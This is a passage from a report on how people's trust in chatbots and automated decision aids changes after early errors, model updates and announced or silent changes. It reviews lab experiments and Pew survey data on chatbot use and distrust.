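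Workplaces offer a more natural comparison, because some people there have to use a system whatever they think of it. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) applied the same reasoning to how people judge each other. Bad first impressions last longer than good ones because people avoid those they dislike, but bad impressions are more likely to change when people keep meeting anyway, as neighbours do. If Joan's employer built a chatbot into her word processor, she would see its answers whether or not she wanted them. Her distrust should then fade faster than that of a colleague who has to seek out a chatbot, provided the chatbot really is better.

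Employers that adopt AI early may also attract people who like it, so the best test would be an interruption that users didn't choose. Larcom, Rauch and Willems studied a strike on the London Underground that forced commuters to try other routes, and some kept their new route. An outage at a popular chatbot might similarly send users back for a day to a rival they gave up on years ago, and some might stay with it.

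## Does trust return when the same system becomes more reliable?

Suppose Joan had kept using the chatbot after it invented the article, and it had slowly improved. She would have seen the better answers, so avoidance couldn't have sustained her distrust. Three studies from a laboratory at Dalhousie University in Canada tested something similar. In each, some participants completed 300 trials with an automated aid whose accuracy rose from no better than a coin toss to perfect. Their trust in the aid didn't rise in any of the three studies.

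### Falling trust in an improving aid

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to play geologists who tested soil by its colour. On each trial, an aid recommended blue or orange. Participants then saw a picture made of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and decided which colour covered more of it. The split was always 51 to 49, which made the task hard enough for advice to be useful. Participants never learned the right answers. After every ten trials, they rated how much they agreed that they could trust the aid, from 0 to 100.

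Of the 98 participants, most of them students, 53 used an aid whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, by ten percentage points every 50 trials. For the other 45, accuracy fell from 100% to 50% at the same rate. The researchers told both groups that accuracy could vary from one soil site to the next, but not when it would change or in which direction.

Trust in the worsening aid fell after a delay, as one would expect. Trust in the improving aid also declined steadily, and it didn't recover even in the last 50 trials, when every recommendation was right.

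In a second experiment, 49 new participants started with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Its accuracy reached 100% in the fourth block of 50 trials and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off.

Both improving aids went through 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% reliability, but one group had already spent 100 trials with its aid at 50% and 60%. That group's trust kept falling over the four shared levels. The bad start may have strongly affected trust, but the groups may also have differed from the outset, because the researchers recruited the 70% group later instead of assigning people to the two aids at random. In the first block, people whose aid started at 70% trusted it less than people whose aid started at 50%.

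Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues also found that trust went from falling to rising at roughly 70% accuracy. The three-to-one ratio of losses to gains in the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues implies a similar threshold, since at that rate trust should fall while an aid is right less than 75% of the time and rise once it does better. But a threshold alone can't explain the first Dalhousie experiment, in which trust kept falling even after the aid passed 75% accuracy halfway through.

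Participants may not have noticed the improvement. Without feedback, a person can judge an aid only by how often it agrees with her. Suppose she would judge 70% of the pictures correctly on her own, and her mistakes are independent of the aid's. An aid that guesses by coin toss would agree with her half the time and a perfect one 70% of the time, so a 50-point gain in accuracy raises agreement by only 20 points. If she overestimates her own accuracy at 80%, she will conclude from 70% agreement that the perfect aid is right only 83% of the time.

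Someone who could get 90% of the pictures right alone would see their agreement with the aid rise from 50% to 90%. This may be why Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust changed more with the aid's accuracy when people were confident in their own ability. Confident people aren't necessarily skilled, but they trust their own judgment enough to check the aid against it.

Dalhousie University's own account of the study suggests another reason. People who decide early on that an aid is useless may stop checking it, so they can't find out that it has improved. But participants with the improving aid became more accurate as it did, so at least some of them must have kept using some of its recommendations.

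### Better results without more trust

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured reliance directly in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. People gave a first answer about each picture, saw the aid's recommendation, and then kept their answer or switched to the aid's. The researchers defined dependence as how often people switched when the aid disagreed with them. They recruited 139 online workers and excluded 59 whose first answers were little better than guesses, leaving 40 people with an improving aid and 40 with a worsening one.

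Average trust was flat and about the same in both groups. Switching, however, rose by about 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid (roughly 10 points over the whole task) and fell by about 3 points per block with the worsening one (roughly 15 points overall). Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

Holland and colleagues take this as a sign that people's dependence on a system can change independently of their trust in it. That may be right, but the same result could occur even if people learned nothing about the aid. People disagree with a perfect aid only when they are wrong. Because they are right most of the time, they are also right in most of their disagreements with an aid that guesses at random. If people feel less sure of their answers when they are wrong, they will switch more often when using the perfect aid.

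Suppose again that someone is right 70% of the time alone. When the aid disagrees with her, she switches in 30% of the cases where her first answer was right and 50% of those where it was wrong. She will switch in 36% of disagreements with an aid that guesses at random and 50% of disagreements with a perfect one. This 14-point rise is as large as the one in the experiment, and it comes entirely from her doubts about particular pictures. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback were similarly better at doubting single answers than at doubting the chatbot.

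Accuracy is a weaker sign of changing reliance than switching is. If *w* is the share of disagreements in which a person follows the aid, whether or not it is right, then:

accuracy with the aid = (1 − *w*) × her own accuracy + *w* × the aid's accuracy

The rise in participants' accuracy in Rittenberg and colleagues' first experiment shows that people were using the aid, but not that they came to rely on it more. A more accurate aid improves people's results even if their behaviour stays the same. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time alone and follows the aid in half of all disagreements will score 60% with an aid that is right half the time and 85% with a perfect one.

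In the second experiment, by contrast, trust rose but accuracy didn't. Participants who started with the 70% aid scored between 80% and 85% in every block, including the three in which the aid was perfect. Every mistake made with a perfect aid means rejecting a correct recommendation, so these participants were still overruling it on 15% to 20% of trials in those blocks.

### What feedback changed

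In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the task with 80 online workers who learned the right answer after every trial. This feedback should have helped if people couldn't see the improvement on their own, and Holland and Neyedli expected trust to follow the aid's reliability this time. Trust stayed flat in both groups, but people who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout than people who had started with the coin-toss one.

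Participants whose aid had just been right 50 times in a row trusted it less than those whose aid had performed at chance over the last 50 trials, even though every participant's aid had been right 225 times out of 300 overall. A person who started with Joan's tally of four good answers and one failure, and counted every result equally, would have ended with an estimate of 75% for either aid. Her estimate would have risen from 53% after the first block with the improving aid, or fallen from 98% after the first block with the worsening one. A person who gave more weight to recent results would have ended up trusting the improved aid more.

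Taken at face value, this is better evidence of a lasting first impression than most of the experiments on early and late errors. It also resembles the insect study by Nourani and colleagues. Among the entomologists who saw the errors first in that study, few reported more trust after a long run of correct identifications.

There are two reasons for caution. The statistical test seems to count each person's six blocks as separate evidence, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. If six blocks provided no more information than one, the result would be barely significant. The published method also includes no trust rating from before the task. If one group happened to be more trusting from the start, that could produce a gap that is there from the first block and never changes, although random assignment makes a large initial difference unlikely.

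The bad start may have affected behaviour too. Participants' accuracy followed the aid's reliability in both groups, but more closely in the group that had started with the perfect aid. In the formula above, a closer link means a larger *w*, so those people probably relied on the aid more, as Holland and Neyedli also conclude. The extra reliance helped them while the aid was good and hurt them once it became worse than their own judgement.

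| Experiment | Right answers shown? | Trust in the improving aid | Trust in the worsening aid | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first | No | Fell (from 50% accuracy) | Fell after a delay | Accuracy rose and fell with the aid's |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, second | No | Rose, then levelled off (from 70% accuracy) | Not tested | Accuracy stayed at 80% to 85% |
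| Holland and colleagues | No | Flat (from 50% accuracy) | Flat, at about the same level | Switching moved with reliability |
| Holland and Neyedli | After every trial | Flat and lower (from 50% accuracy) | Flat and higher | Accuracy followed the aid's, more so in the worsening group |

The studies differ on whether trust falls or stays the same after a bad start, and on whether the group with the bad start ends up less trusting than the other group. When people saw the recommendation may explain some of these differences. In the earliest study they saw it before the picture, while in the next they saw it after committing to an answer. Holland and colleagues suggest that answering first may change how people see the advice. The participants also differed, since most of those in the earliest study were students and those in the later studies were paid online workers.

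The finding that holds up across the studies is that trust ratings don't rise as an aid improves from 50% reliability, even though people keep using it and get better results from it.

### Experiments in which opinions did catch up

Three Australian experiments gave a more hopeful result. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from them, covering 240 students who had classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned the right answer and estimated how likely the aid was to be right about the next one. In one condition, the aid was right 55% of the time for 40 ships and 95% of the time for the next 40, and then the cycle repeated. In another, its accuracy dropped from 90% to 30% and later returned to 90%.

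On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy, but lagged behind it and never quite reached it. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), which first reported two of the experiments, found that a period of low reliability reduced students' estimates during the more reliable period that followed. The paper describes this effect as durable.

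Trust can lag behind reliability without being biased, though. Someone who starts with Joan's tally and sees the aid get 22 of 40 answers right, then 38 of 40, should estimate its accuracy at 75%, even though it has now reached 95%. She has no way of knowing that the early results are out of date.

In fact, few students kept a tally of that kind. Strickland and colleagues compared several models of how people learn, and the one that fitted best overall assumes that people keep two running estimates. After each result, both estimates move part of the way towards 100% if the aid was right, or towards 0% if it was wrong:

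new estimate = old estimate + rate × (result − old estimate)

One estimate moves slowly, by an average of 1% to 4% of the distance depending on the condition, while the other moves faster, by 11% to 44%. People normally rely on the slow estimate, but when the two are far enough apart (about 30 points in most conditions), they infer that something has changed and switch to the fast one.

Suppose Joan's slow and fast estimates of a chatbot's reliability both start at 50%. Each answer moves them 3% and 35% of the way, respectively, toward 100% if it is right or 0% if it is wrong. Three right answers in a row raise the slow estimate to 54% and the fast one to 86%. Because they are now more than 30 points apart, she goes by the fast one and thinks the chatbot is rather good. One wrong answer then lowers the fast estimate to 56% and the slow one to 53%, close to where she began. In this model,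 trust can return quickly, but it isn't secure until the slow estimate catches up, which takes dozens of answers.

The students varied a great deal. Among those whose estimates clearly favoured one model, a simple tally fit best for at most 9% in any condition. A model with no learning fit best for as many as 47%, in the condition where the aid's accuracy only dipped to 70% for a while. This fits Biswas and colleagues' finding that some people never revise their estimate of an AI.

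It isn't clear why opinions followed reliability in Australia and not in Canada. Feedback can't fully explain the difference, because Holland and Neyedli provided it too. The changes in the ship experiments were larger and more sudden, often 40 points at once instead of 10, so they were easier to notice. The researchers in those experiments also asked a different question, how likely the next classification was to be correct. That question has a right answer, and students had just seen new evidence about it. People responding to "I can trust the automated system" have to decide for themselves what trust means. Someone could agree that the aid has been right 50 times in a row and still say she doesn't trust it, because it might go wrong again.

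In the ship experiments, as in the Canadian ones, people's behaviour did not always match their beliefs about the aid. Students accepted advice more often when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classification. This is sensible, because advice from an aid less accurate than oneself usually makes things worse. But Hutchinson and colleagues found that students' acceptance of advice matched their estimates less closely after they had experienced low reliability.

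### Would a chatbot user notice the improvement?

Small changes in reliability are hard to detect, even for people looking for them. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect phone screens for scratches. After a training phase, the aid's accuracy stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 points without warning. Participants pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

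The researchers estimated that the aid's accuracy would have to drop by 16 to 18 percentage points for half of people to report the decline within 20 trials, which is more than any drop they tested. For half to report it within 100 trials, the drop would have to be about 5 points if the aid had started at 90% accuracy and 2.5 if it had started at 75%. The 2.5-point figure is partly due to false alarms, since the fitted model implies that a typical participant using the 75% aid had a 31% chance of reporting a decline within 100 trials when there had been none.

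Tan and colleagues tested only declines, but random variation also hides improvements. Suppose a chatbot's accuracy on Joan's questions rises from 80% to 90%. In 20 answers, she should expect two errors instead of four. The old version would have made two or fewer errors about a fifth of the time, so a good run of 20 is weak evidence of improvement. She would also have to check all 20 answers, and she isn't watching for a change.

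A chatbot user is in some ways better placed to regain trust than the people in the Dalhousie experiments. Those participants had sat through about 45 wrong recommendations by the time their aid reached 70%, which is a much worse start than one invented article among several useful answers. The better result with the 70% aid suggests that a milder start does less lasting harm. The participants also had little reason to expect the aid to improve. The researchers had told the first group that accuracy might vary with the soil, whereas most people know that software gets updated, though how much an announced update helps is a separate question.

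On the other hand, participants couldn't avoid seeing the aid's advice, so trust may recover less often among users who are free to leave.

*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, covers longer periods and comes closer to ordinary use. In one experiment, people planned deliveries with an AI whose performance changed over four sessions in two weeks. The thesis also draws on interviews with logistics staff who had worked with an AI planning tool for several years. Across its studies, trust and reliance again changed in different ways. But the thesis reports that early experiences could anchor people's behaviour, leading them to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time, whereas in the Dalhousie studies it was mainly the ratings that failed to adjust.

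The thesis also found that people became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they grew familiar with it. This would help a chatbot that performed badly one day in its first week, provided the user kept using it. The same tolerance could do harm if the tool was getting worse, because a planner used to dismissing its mistakes might not notice an increase.

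## Do people give a new version a fresh start?

In most of the experiments on improving systems, researchers didn't tell participants when the system got better, so participants had to work out for themselves that its old errors were no longer relevant. When a company announces a new model, users have a reason to set the old model's errors aside. If they believe the announcement, they should judge the new model mainly by its own answers, and an early failure should matter much less.

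Whether people give a new version a fresh start depends on what they think went wrong. Joan might blame the invented article on a fault in one model, which its makers could fix. But when she tells her friends that these programs make things up, she is talking about chatbots in general, including any new version.

### A notice that the model has changed

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested the effect of an announcement after a run of errors. The researchers showed 300 people 30 pictures each. Half the participants saw shapes and the other half saw animals. A simulated AI named each picture, and the participant judged whether the name was right. Some pictures showed things that almost everyone knows, such as a rectangle or a cat. Others showed obscure animals, such as the markhor, or made-up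 shapes. Participants never learned the right answers, so they could reliably catch the AI's errors only on the familiar pictures.

The AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, four of the five groups each read a different message from the AI: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or a report of a technical update to its model. The fifth group read no message. After each set of ten, everyone filled in a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 7.

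| | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust after the first ten pictures (80% right) | 3.94 | 4.42 |
| Average trust after the next ten (20% right) | 3.20 | 3.72 |
| Final trust: update notice compared with no message | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Final trust: update notice compared with a promise | +0.67 | +0.75 |
| Final trust: update notice compared with a denial | +0.95 | +1.06 |
| Final trust: apology compared with a denial | +0.55 | +0.60 |

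The comparisons of final trust adjust for each person's earlier trust in the AI. People who read the update notice ended up about 0.7 points more trusting than people who read nothing, which is about as much as trust had fallen during the run of errors. Their average trust also rose above its level after the first ten pictures, although the AI was only as accurate as it had been then. This rise is less certain than the difference between the two groups, because the reported tests compare the messages with each other and not with trust after the first ten pictures.

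Joan's tally shows what a fresh start would look like. Suppose she begins with 4 successes and 1 failure and can spot every error. She expects 80% accuracy after the first ten pictures and 56% after the next ten. If she counts all 30 pictures equally, she ends at 63%. If she believes a new model took over for the last ten and ignores the earlier pictures, she ends at 80%, the same as after the first ten. So an unbiased person could recover fully with a notice of the new model, but only partly without it, as participants did. Because a full recovery could be unbiased, only the rise above the starting level looks like optimism about updates.

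The other messages did less to restore trust. A promise had almost no effect compared with silence. An apology seems to have raised trust by about 0.3 points, but that isn't among the significant differences the researchers report. Some participants doubted that a machine could make a sincere promise, and one assumed that the AI had already been doing its best. By contrast, a participant who read the update notice wrote, "I trusted it almost completely again after it informed me of technical improvements."

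In the apology experiments described earlier, a hint that an AI would improve did not restore reliance on it. One difference is that the hint was about a future improvement, whereas the update notice reported one already made. People who think a machine can't learn from its mistakes may still believe that its makers can replace it.

Another difference is that those experiments measured how far people followed advice. Pareek and colleagues recorded whether participants agreed with the AI on each picture, but they used the questionnaire to compare the messages. Their result is therefore about what people say, and the earlier studies give many examples of ratings and behaviour changing independently.

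Only 30 people also saw each message in each task, although the two tasks gave very similar results. The session took about 14 minutes, so people saw the notice moments after the errors and had to keep using the AI, whereas Joan would have to hear about the update after years away.

The update notice, like the other three messages, began by acknowledging that the person's trust had fallen and ended by expressing hope of regaining it. This shared wording can't by itself explain why the notice worked better than the promise and the denial, but a notice without it might work less well. The new version was also better than the one that had just failed, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a notice followed by the same errors.

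Participants had also seen the AI do well before it did badly, so the experiment shows how people recover from a late failure, not an early one.

### Changes that nobody announces

Developers also replace models without telling users, or with only a brief mention. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice. In each of eight rounds, 252 participants saw a portrait from the American Civil War era and a list of similar faces that a face-recognition model had picked from a database. They searched the list for other photographs of the same person. The researchers switched at random between two Microsoft models, from 2017 and 2021. After every round except the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous round.

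In the researchers' own tests, the newer model retrieved 76% of the correct matches and the older one 54%. The newer model also returned about 20 faces per search instead of 378, and participants could see both numbers when they compared two rounds. They still judged correctly whether the model had changed only 49% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't, so their reports were not a useful sign of a real change.

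The task made changes hard to spot. Nearly every round used a different portrait, and some faces are harder to match than others, so a poor list could result from a hard portrait. The models also alternated at random. A chatbot user who gets one lasting upgrade has more time to notice it but, unlike these participants, may not be looking for it.

They did rate the newer model's accuracy a little higher than the older one's, at 34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing which model was which. In Lee and See's terms, this is poor resolution, since their opinions changed much less than the models' performance did.

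Participants also got better results with the newer model, identifying 63% of the correct matches on its lists, compared with 56% on the older model's. Mohanty and colleagues describe this as a marginal improvement, but these percentages exclude correct matches that the models failed to list. If the newer model listed 76% of all correct matches and the older one 54%, as in the tests, participants found roughly 48% of all correct matches with the newer model and 30% with the older one. As in the Dalhousie experiments, people could benefit from a better system without realising how much better it was.

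Suspecting that the model had changed had little effect on people's behaviour. Participants who thought it had switched scrolled through about two more faces on average, but they didn't spend more time searching or compare more pictures closely. However, they hadn't experienced a bad failure, so they had little distrust to overcome.

The researchers then asked ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old portraits, to keep diaries for two weeks. The site had added the newer model and a button for switching between the two models, which were labelled "old" and "new" with no further explanation. Across 100 photographs, users preferred the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Most users favoured the new model overall, but one called the old one "way more preferable" because it gave him a longer list to explore.

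Knowing the model was new didn't give these users an accurate idea of what had changed. One decided the new model could read words written on the photographs. Two thought the old model focused especially on hats. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. All ten were already active on the site, so the study can't show whether a new model would bring back someone who had left. It does suggest that those who return will explain the differences in their own ways, sometimes wrongly.

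### Judging a new version by its reasons

In one experiment in *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. In two others, 806 people predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. An AI gave its prediction for each case and highlighted the two facts that had influenced it most. After 15 cases, the researchers announced a model update to all participants. For the next 15, everyone doing the same task saw the same predictions, but the highlighted facts differed between groups.

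In one of the loan experiments, the old model highlighted facts that most people consider irrelevant, such as the borrower's home state and the month of the loan. For some participants, the updated model highlighted credit score and income instead. The other experiment did the reverse, so the model's reasons got worse by human standards.

The change in reasons had no reliable effect on how often people followed the AI's predictions, but their stated trust moved in the expected direction. Compared with people whose model kept its old reasons, those who saw a complete change for the better gained about a quarter of a standard deviation more trust, and those who saw a complete change for the worse lost about a fifth. Both results were borderline statistically significant. The effects were larger and clearer among participants who had best understood the old model, at about half a standard deviation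 in each direction. With mushrooms, which most people know little about, the new reasons had no detectable effect on trust.

A fresh start therefore doesn't remove people's preconceptions. Those who know a subject check a new model's reasoning against what they already believe, even when its answers are no better or worse. Joan might warm to a new chatbot that looks for articles in the archives she would have chosen, before she has checked any of them. She might also rate a better model lower because its approach is unfamiliar.

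Participants who noticed a bigger change in the reasons also tended to think the new model was more accurate, although nobody had shown them its accuracy. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements because companies advertise new products that way. This would help explain why trust rose above its starting level after the notice in the picture experiment. However, the link between noticing a change and believing the model was more accurate is only a correlation, and because all the participants knew about the update, the study can't show how the announcement itself affected trust.

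### When old trust does the damage

A user who carries over her old opinion of a system can trust the new version too much as well as too little. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that a diagnostic model is 95% accurate for her older patients. An update raises its overall accuracy to 98% but introduces new errors for older patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she keeps accepting the model's advice in the cases where it has become worse.

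Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this with a simulated assembly line, where people learned over many rounds when to accept an AI's recommendation and when to overrule it. After round 75, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. The person and the AI together then did worse than before if the new AI made errors in cases the old one had got right, and better if it didn't.

Suppose Joan asks an old chatbot to translate 100 Dutch sentences, and it gets 95 right. She finds 100 references herself because the chatbot would get only 60 right, and she gets 90. Together they score 185 out of 200. A new model gets 90 translations and 99 references right, so it is much better overall (189, compared with the old chatbot's 155). But if Joan keeps dividing the work the same way, their combined score drops to 180. If she gave the new model the references too, the score would be 189.

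She still trusts the translations, so she gets five fewer correct answers than she used to. She also misses nine correct answers she could now get on references, because she still distrusts the chatbot there, but she never had those answers before and won't notice they're missing. This may be why outdated distrust is harder to notice than outdated trust. A reader may eventually tell a user that her chatbot has started mistranslating letters, but nobody will tell her that it could have helped her finish her footnotes sooner.

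Bansal and colleagues propose training each new model with a penalty for errors that its predecessor didn't make. On data from three high-stakes areas, they could often avoid many such errors with little loss of overall accuracy, although avoiding all of them reduced accuracy more. This method would protect the trust that users had correctly placed in the old model. It would not help people like Joan, whose difficulty is that the new model is right where the old one was wrong.

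### When one system's failure counts against others

In the studies described so far, participants judged a new version of a system they had already used. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, asked whether people hold one algorithm's failure against a different algorithm. Across 13 experiments with 3,724 people, they compared this tendency with how people generalise from one person's failure to another person.

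In the first experiment, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had fallen from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state recalculated it. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would be to miscalculate. Other experiments used different government services and different groups of people.

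| Participants | What went wrong | Another algorithm will fail (1–7) | Another person will fail (1–7) | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people matched to the US population | Social security payments | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| 202 people trained or working in technology | Fraud checks on benefit claims | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
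| 502 online workers | Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

These effects are modest. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one judging an algorithm would expect more errors about 60% of the time in the first three experiments and 65% in the fourth. Technical experience didn't remove the difference, and in the fourth experiment neither did a good score on a 16-question test about AI.

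Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people thinking that algorithms are all much alike. In the fourth experiment, participants rated algorithms doing this kind of work as more similar to one another (5.6 out of 7) than people doing it (4.5). Statistically, this difference in ratings accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected failure between algorithms and people. But participants gave these ratings after predicting whether the second algorithm would fail, so they might have rated algorithms as similar partly to justify their prediction.

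A further experiment, with 403 people, gives better evidence because the researchers changed the belief directly. They told half the participants that states hire different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. Participants who weren't told this rated another failure as more likely for an algorithm (5.28) than for a person (4.39). Among those who were told, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

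None of these comparisons includes people who judged the second algorithm without first reading about a failure, so some of the gap could come from participants' existing low opinion of government algorithms. The researchers tried to address this in several experiments by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of all such calculations were inaccurate. The experiment on contractors is also evidence against this explanation, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after participants learned that algorithms differ. Even so, the results show how much more people generalize from one failure when judging algorithms than when judging humans, but not how much a single story lowers trust in AI.

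The effect also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. They rated the chance of error at 4.30 in that case, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone. This is weaker support for the explanation, because a person should catch some errors no matter how similar the algorithms are.

Reading about the failures affected what people said they would do. Among 201 parents and expectant parents, those who had read about an algorithm's errors rated their reluctance to apply for family benefits in a state that used an algorithm at 3.97 out of 7. Those who had read about a person's errors rated their reluctance to apply in a state that used a person at 2.93. In a nationally representative sample, the gap for disability benefits was about half as large. Nobody applied for anything, but these people were ready to avoid a system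 because of a failure that had happened to someone else, in another state, with different software. The BeanFest players who read false warnings did much the same.

### A faulty version or a faulty technology?

The two sets of findings are compatible. Pareek and colleagues found that people trusted a system again after learning that its model had changed. Longoni and colleagues' participants were given no sign that the second algorithm was newer or better than the first, and they never saw it work. An update notice gives people a reason to think that a particular fault has been fixed, but much less reason to change their minds if they think the fault is inherent in the technology.

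Suppose Joan will use a chatbot only if she expects it to be right at least 70% of the time. She thinks chatbots that habitually invent things are right 50% of the time and other chatbots 90%. A company announces a new model, and she accepts that it has fixed any faults specific to the old one. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that all chatbots habitually invent things, she expects the new model to be right 78% of the time and tries it. If she thinks the chance is 70%, she expects it to be right only 62% of the time and stays away, even though she believes the announcement just as much.

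Neither Joan need be irrational. Algorithms that different contractors built for different states may have little in common, but chatbots from different companies can share methods and training data, and therefore faults. Someone who caught one chatbot inventing a reference in 2023 had good reason to suspect the others. But it would be a mistake to assume that chatbots will always have a fault that was common then.

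An early failure probably makes users more likely to blame chatbots in general than one version, though none of these experiments tested that. A regular user who has had a hundred good answers can blame a few bad ones on the current version, but a new user who is given an invented article in her fourth session may conclude that all chatbots do this. If so, update notices work best on regular users, who need them least.

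The earlier calculation, based on the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues measured, assumed that Joan saw each release as a new system, so her distrust faded with each one. If she sees every release as another chatbot with the same basic flaw, a new release gives her no reason to be less distrustful.

### Product names and silent changes

These studies didn't use today's chatbots or vary the name of a product, so what they imply about names and silent changes is inference.

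A shared name probably makes it harder for former users to notice that the product has changed. Companies can show an update notice to people who open the product, but Joan doesn't open it. She sees the name in a headline or hears it from a friend, and it reminds her of the article that didn't exist. A new name might weaken that link, but the company would lose the trust that satisfied users had built up under the old one. The change would help with Joan only if she blames that product rather than chatbots in general.

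One product name can also cover several models at once. If Joan goes back because her friend recommended the newest model, but the product gives her an older or cheaper one, she may blame the newest model for the errors she sees. She would then have been disappointed a second time without having used the newest model.

For people who kept using the AI, not announcing an upgrade mainly slows the growth of their trust. Suppose a user starts with Joan's tally, sees a chatbot get 32 of 40 answers right and then, after an unannounced upgrade, sees it get 19 of 20 right. If she counts all the answers together, she expects 85% accuracy. If she had known about the upgrade and started again from her original tally, she would expect 92%, much closer to the new model's 95%. Starting again is also fairly safe if the new model is no better. After 16 right answers out of 20, she would be back at 80%.

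When companies don't say whether a model has changed, users also have to guess, and the portrait experiment suggests that they guess badly. Someone who gets three poor answers in a week may decide that the company has quietly made its chatbot worse, when she has only asked harder questions. Someone else may mistake a real improvement for luck. If Joan tried a chatbot again and it found her a genuine article, she couldn't tell from that one answer whether the model had improved or she had asked about a better-known canal.

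## What do surveys show about failure, trust and use over the years?

Joan has avoided chatbots for three years, far longer than any of the experiments lasted, but surveys cover periods that long. If many people are like her, surveys should find a large group of former users who say they stopped because of a bad answer. The surveys should also show that most of these people haven't tried a recent model and that they underestimate what AI can do.

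To find these people, pollsters would need to ask respondents whether they have ever used a chatbot, whether they still do, why they stopped and which model they last tried. Most pollsters ask about current use and opinions instead, so their polls test the claim only indirectly.

### Why people say they don't use chatbots

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, between 17 and 23 February 2026. They asked whether people "ever use" an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 49% said yes. They then asked the 2,502 people who said no how much each of five things was a reason. The answers appear in Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), *Why don’t people use chatbots?*

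| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 11% |

Many non-users say they distrust chatbots' answers, though they could name several reasons and more of them named lack of interest. Non-users are 51% of US adults, and about 23% of all US adults avoid chatbots and call inaccuracy a major reason. The share of adults who have given up chatbots completely, mainly because of wrong answers, therefore can't be much above 23%.

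It could also be close to zero, because Pew didn't separate people who had stopped using chatbots from people who had never used them. Someone who has never used one may doubt its accuracy because of a news story or a friend like Joan. Someone who isn't interested may also agree that inaccuracy is a reason when a pollster suggests it.

Joan would be hard to classify in Pew's survey. If she still opens a chatbot twice a year, she might say that she does "ever use" one, and Pew would not ask her why she uses it so little. Pew found that 15% of adults use chatbots, but less often than several times a week. Some may have cut back after a bad answer, while others may never have had much to ask.

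Among non-users, 5% said they were extremely or very likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, 16% said somewhat likely, and 67% said unlikely. If some of them stay away because they distrust the answers, they don't expect newer models to fix the problem soon, or they don't care enough to find out.

But people who avoid chatbots can now encounter AI in search results. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries there. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI answers without using a chatbot. Joan may be one of them. If so, she sees some evidence about newer AI even if she doesn't look for it, although a search summary may be worse than the best chatbot's answer.

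### More people use AI, and few of them like where it is going

In August 2024, 33% of US adults told Pew they had used a chatbot. A year and a half later, in 2026, 49% said they use one. These figures probably understate the rise, because Pew changed its question from "Have you ever used" a chatbot to "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have answered yes to the old question and should answer no to the new one.

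Use of ChatGPT alone rose similarly. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*, 18% of adults had used it in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. In 2026, with the new question wording, 44% said they use it.

So more people have started using ChatGPT than have stopped, but we can't tell from these totals how many did either. The published figures would be the same if 10% of adults started between 2025 and 2026 and nobody stopped, or if 18% started and 8% stopped. If Pew had asked both versions of the question in 2026, the difference between the two results would have been the share of former users.

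People's opinions of AI have not improved as their use of it has grown. In the February survey, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots (66% use them), yet they are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm both society and them personally.

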